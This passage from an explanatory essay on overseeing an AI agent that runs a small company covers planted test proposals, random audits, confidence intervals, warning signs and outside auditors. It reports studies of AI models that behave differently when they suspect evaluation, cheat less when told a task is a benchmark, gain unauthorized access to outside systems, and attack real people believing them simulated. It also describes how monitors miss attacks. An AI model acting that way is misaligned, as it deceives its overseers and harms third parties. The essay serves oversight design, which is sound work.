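| Actions that the automated reviewer blocked | 2.5 | 913 |
| Total | 11.5 | 4,198 |

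In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The company would need almost six months to collect that many ratings. As a rough estimate from the curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted, a year's 4,198 ratings would achieve about 35 percent of the improvement gained by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000. A second year would raise this to 47 percent. If the three principals made all 36 judgements every day, they would have 13,140 ratings after one year and reach 54 percent. These figures are probably too high, because a yes or no about one plan may provide less information than a choice between two, and tired people are less consistent than the model that labeled the comparisons.

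The number of ratings also limits how hard the company can push the AI toward high scores. If one rating in a hundred is relevant to a given decision, the AI has about 42 relevant ratings. By the same theory, the safe divergence is then around log 42, or 3.7, which is roughly the divergence produced by picking the best of 110 proposals. The theory gives only the order of magnitude, but an AI that picks the best of 100,000 proposals by predicted approval is probably choosing one because its approval was overestimated.

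A year of ratings could therefore adjust a model that the developer has already trained well. The AI could learn, for instance, how many late parcels the principals will tolerate to save $900 a week on delivery. But the ratings are much too few to teach it about rare dangers. About 18 irreversible actions a year are harmful, and two careful overseers refuse 16 of them and approve the other two, so a reward model's training data would include only 16 of the company's worst mistakes marked as bad, and two similar ones marked as good. For dangers like these, a written rule such as "never make it harder for customers to get money we owe them" can do more than the ratings.

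The company could exclude irreversible actions from the training data. It would then have 2,373 ratings a year, and the improvement would fall from 35 to 25 percent of the range. The AI would get less practice at winning the approvals that matter most, though it could still learn the same people's habits from the plans they rate. To help with this, the fourth overseer, the retired customer service manager, could judge all five irreversible actions a day and rate nothing used in training. Each of those actions would then need a yes from someone whose approval the AI has never been trained to win. The work would take 110 minutes a day, including ten for the daily summary.

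## Checking whether the oversight works

The example company now has four overseers, a short list of actions that always need their approval, and an automated reviewer. In its estimates, the company assumes that a careful overseer refuses 80 percent of harmful actions. Nobody has checked this, or whether the AI behaves as well in the 9,800 minor actions it takes each day without approval as in the work its overseers see.

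The company needs a separate test for each assumption, because one can fail while the other holds. Attentive overseers can refuse every bad contract but miss that the AI is making refunds harder to get, because they aren't looking there. If the AI behaves well, its overseers can stop reading, and nobody will notice until the AI makes a serious mistake.

### Planting bad proposals

The company can't work out from real decisions what share of harmful actions its overseers catch. The AI proposes only about 18 harmful irreversible actions a year, and the overseers know only about the ones they refuse. (The company's numbers are invented.) Sampling ordinary work doesn't help much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 pieces of work, 20 of them defective. A typical sample of 100 contains two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate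 by 50 percentage points.

The company can get more cases by planting harmful proposals. Someone writes one, and the harness puts it among the real proposals, records the overseer's answer, and cancels the action if the overseer approves it. Anthropic's vendor did this once with each of its 1,053 testers, but a company can do it regularly.

Suppose the overseers refuse 40 of 50 planted proposals. Their measured catch rate is 80 percent, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval is

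p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.8 ± 0.11

or 69 to 91 percent. This formula is unreliable for small samples. The table uses a better one, the Wilson interval.

| Planted proposals | Refused | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49 to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58 to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67 to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74 to 85% |

With ten planted actions, the company can barely distinguish a careful overseer from one who guesses at random. Fifty are enough to show a serious problem, and halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many. The fourth overseer, who judges every irreversible action, has ten spare minutes a day. Judging a planted action takes 20 minutes, so the company can plant one every other day and reach 50 in 100 days. The other three overseers take turns giving the second judgement, so each sees only about 17 of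 the 50, too few for a precise individual score.

The result also depends on how realistic the test cases are. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an automated monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but still treated the monitor's later counts as lower bounds because it could miss other cases. In another AISI study, a monitor missed less than 1 percent of harmful actions in a simple test and up to 23 percent in a harder one (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*).

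The company should therefore base its planted proposals on its own past mistakes and near misses. The proposals should look like the AI's real requests, with the same format and equally convincing reasons. Some should be bad because of something they leave out. A second model can help write them, but the AI that runs the company shouldn't, because it would learn which bad proposals get through. For the same reason, the company should keep the answers out of the AI's training data.

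Overseers should know that some proposals are planted, but not which ones. After each answer, they should learn right away whether the proposal was planted, since programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more hidden defects after seeing which of their solutions had failed. The principals should also count false alarms, meaning the good proposals each overseer refuses.

Planting also makes overseers more alert. With one planted action every other day, about one irreversible request in 11 is a test, whereas one real request in 100 is harmful. People notice common dangers more easily than rare ones, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. A company that tested its overseers for one week and then stopped would probably overestimate their catch rate for the rest of the year.

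The principals should decide in advance what result would make them change the arrangement. If the overseers refuse only 30 of 50 planted actions, the interval is 46 to 72 percent, which rules out the assumed 80 percent. At a catch rate of 60 percent, two overseers would let through about 3.7 harmful irreversible actions a year, the number the company expected with only one overseer, instead of the 2.0 it expected with two. The overseers would then need fewer requests, more time or better evidence. If most of the misses are of one kind, such as leases that renew automatically, a fixed rule may be enough. The principals should relax the arrangement only if the lower end of the interval is above the catch rate they need.

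### Random audits and the rule of three

To find out how the AI behaves where nobody looks, the company can have software pick finished actions at random for an overseer to check against outside evidence. If a share p of all actions is bad, the chance that n checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n clean checks, the overseers can therefore be 95 percent confident that

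p < 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The principals already used it when they asked for 59 correct predictions in a row to show an error rate below 5 percent. If there is one fault among the checks, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The rule assumes that auditors recognize every fault they see. If they notice only a share k of the faults, the limit becomes 3/(kn). The table shows how many bad actions a day the AI could still be taking after a series of audits that found no faults. The last column sets k to 13.6 percent, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

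| Audits | Clean checks | Possible bad actions a day if auditors notice every fault | If they notice 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two a day for a year | 730 | 41 | 302 |
| All 36 daily judgements for five weeks | 1,260 | 24 | 175 |
| All 36 daily judgements for 250 days | 9,000 | 3 | 25 |

The company has time only for the first row, because its other three overseers have 24 minutes a day left after the planted cases. The last row would take all the judgements that three overseers can make in 250 days. Its result would also depend on the AI staying the same for those 250 days, but a measurement of an agent's reliability can go out of date in about five weeks.

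Audits can rule out common faults but not rare ones. If one action in 100 were bad, 300 checks by good auditors would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem. But even 9,000 checks would include only four or five irreversible actions. To be 95 percent confident that the AI causes less than one disaster a year, the overseers would need about 11 million checks that find nothing wrong, which would take more than 800 years at 36 checks a day.

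Suppose the AI is about to make one ruinous payment. Auditors who check 36 of that day's 10,000 actions at random have a 0.36 percent chance of seeing it, and only after the money is gone. If the payment needs approval, an overseer always sees it first. An overseer who catches only 13.6 percent of harmful requests is still about 38 times as likely to stop the payment as a perfect auditor is to find it afterwards.

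Serious incidents can be very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. A targeted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as severe.

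A random sample of 9,000 from those 481 million would have had about a one in 13,000 chance of including any of the four. For rare events, a targeted search works much better than random sampling, but it can miss whatever the searchers didn't think to look for. Finding all four known incidents again was reassuring, but it is also consistent with a catch rate as low as 47 percent.

Random audits measure how often the AI goes wrong, but not whether it behaves better when it expects someone to check. To test that, the overseers could pick a few suppliers at random and truthfully tell the AI that they will check most orders to those suppliers. They would then audit the same number of orders spread across all the other suppliers and compare the two groups. If 1 percent of the watched orders and 3 percent of the others had faults, about 760 audits of each kind would give the overseers an 80 percent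 chance of detecting the difference. At 36 judgements a day, both sets of audits would take six weeks. If the rates were 1 and 1.5 percent, the overseers would need about 7,700 audits of each kind.

### When the AI can tell that it is in a test

The principals could also stage a situation, such as leaving a spending limit switched off to see whether the AI overspends. Developers run many such tests before they release a model. But good behavior in these tests is weak evidence if the AI can recognize them.

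Suppose the principals think there is a 20 percent chance that their AI favors certain suppliers and would overpay them in one case out of ten when it expects nobody to notice. It then passes 50 staged tests. If it can't recognize tests, the chance that it favors suppliers falls to

0.2 × 0.9⁵⁰ / (0.2 × 0.9⁵⁰ + 0.8) = 0.1 percent

If the AI recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, it overpays in only 1 percent of tests. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 in the formula gives 13 percent, so 50 clean results barely reassure the principals.

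In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, a Chinese news report from December 2026. This doesn't mean that the model believed it was being evaluated or acted differently.

There is some evidence that models act differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a staged task in which they could cheat. When the instructions added that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison covers one artificial task and is based on a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

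Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic reported little about how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

A model may also behave worse if it thinks a situation isn't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replays, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. Good behavior when a model believes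 this deserves much less weight, because it may depend on that belief.

This is a strong reason to audit real work and to choose which actions to audit only after the AI has finished them, as with Christiano's random questions. The AI could still behave differently where it leaves few records, so some audits should start from a bank payment or a customer's complaint instead of the AI's log.

### Warning signs between tests

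Planted cases and audits take months to produce clear results. Meanwhile, the principals can watch a few figures that the harness already records. The thresholds below are judgement calls based on the company's normal figures, and other companies would need their own.

| Warning sign | Threshold for the example company | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate near 100% | Overseers approve more than 95% of the plans the AI was unsure about in a month | The AI has become too cautious about what it can predict |
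| Less time per decision | The median falls below half the planned time, which is 15 minutes for a plan and 20 for an irreversible action | Better summaries |
| Fewer questions from the AI | Fewer than 20 in two weeks, compared with the usual 42 | The AI has learned what its overseers want |
| Surprises from outside the reports | One serious surprise, or three minor ones in a month | The summary had to leave something out |

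A high approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the overseers are approving. About 99 percent of the company's irreversible actions are harmless, so overseers are right to approve nearly all of them. But the AI sends them some plans because it can't predict whether they will approve them. If they approve almost all of those, either the AI should have been able to predict this or the overseers have stopped judging the plans.

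The other figures help distinguish these explanations. If the AI asks less because it has learned, it should keep predicting the overseers' answers correctly on plans the harness picks at random. If better summaries have made decisions faster, the catch rate on planted proposals shouldn't fall. The principals should avoid rewarding overseers for slow decisions, because an overseer can leave a request open without reviewing it.

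Overseers should respond fastest to surprises. If a customer phones to ask where the refund form went, and no summary mentioned a change to the page, the AI's reports have failed. The overseers should go back to approving every plan until they know why the summaries left out the change, and they should look for other omissions from the same period.

### Checking the overseers from outside

The overseers' own tests can share their blind spots. If all three owners quietly prefer fewer refunds, none of them is likely to plant a proposal that hides the refund form. Someone outside the group should choose some of the planted cases and audits.

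Two large AI developers have recently let outsiders in to check their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic withholds some information, including customer data and, in most cases, details of its models' architecture, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

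Anthropic can't veto what the six METR employees publish. But it can require them to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR keeps the right to disclose what access it had.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the gaps, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the redacted evidence.

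An earlier METR review shows what outsiders can add. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything, though it made no redactions. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misaligned behavior was low in July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards, and doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk, as 春夏冬 recounts. When their own tests come back clean, the example company's principals should likewise ask whether the results would have been different if something had been wrong.

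OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar program in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

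Critics quickly objected that the access was too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the program with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization. Apollo's agreement lets it explain the limits of its work publicly, so outsiders are less likely to mistake a narrow assessment for a thorough one.

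In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on outside auditors, which is that AI companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. She wants more of the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop such standards. The example company is easier to audit, because an outsider can check whether a supplier delivered or whether an overseer read a contract.

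The company could hire an accountant for one day twice a year. In eight hours, the accountant can ask overseers to explain 48 randomly chosen approvals. If the overseers can't explain one in ten of all their approvals, the accountant has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that they can't explain. If the problem affects one approval in 1,000, such as an occasional favor to a friend's firm, the chance is about 5 percent. The accountant should therefore also check payments to the overseers' friends and relatives. The contract should let the accountant tell the company's lenders about any records the principals refused to show.
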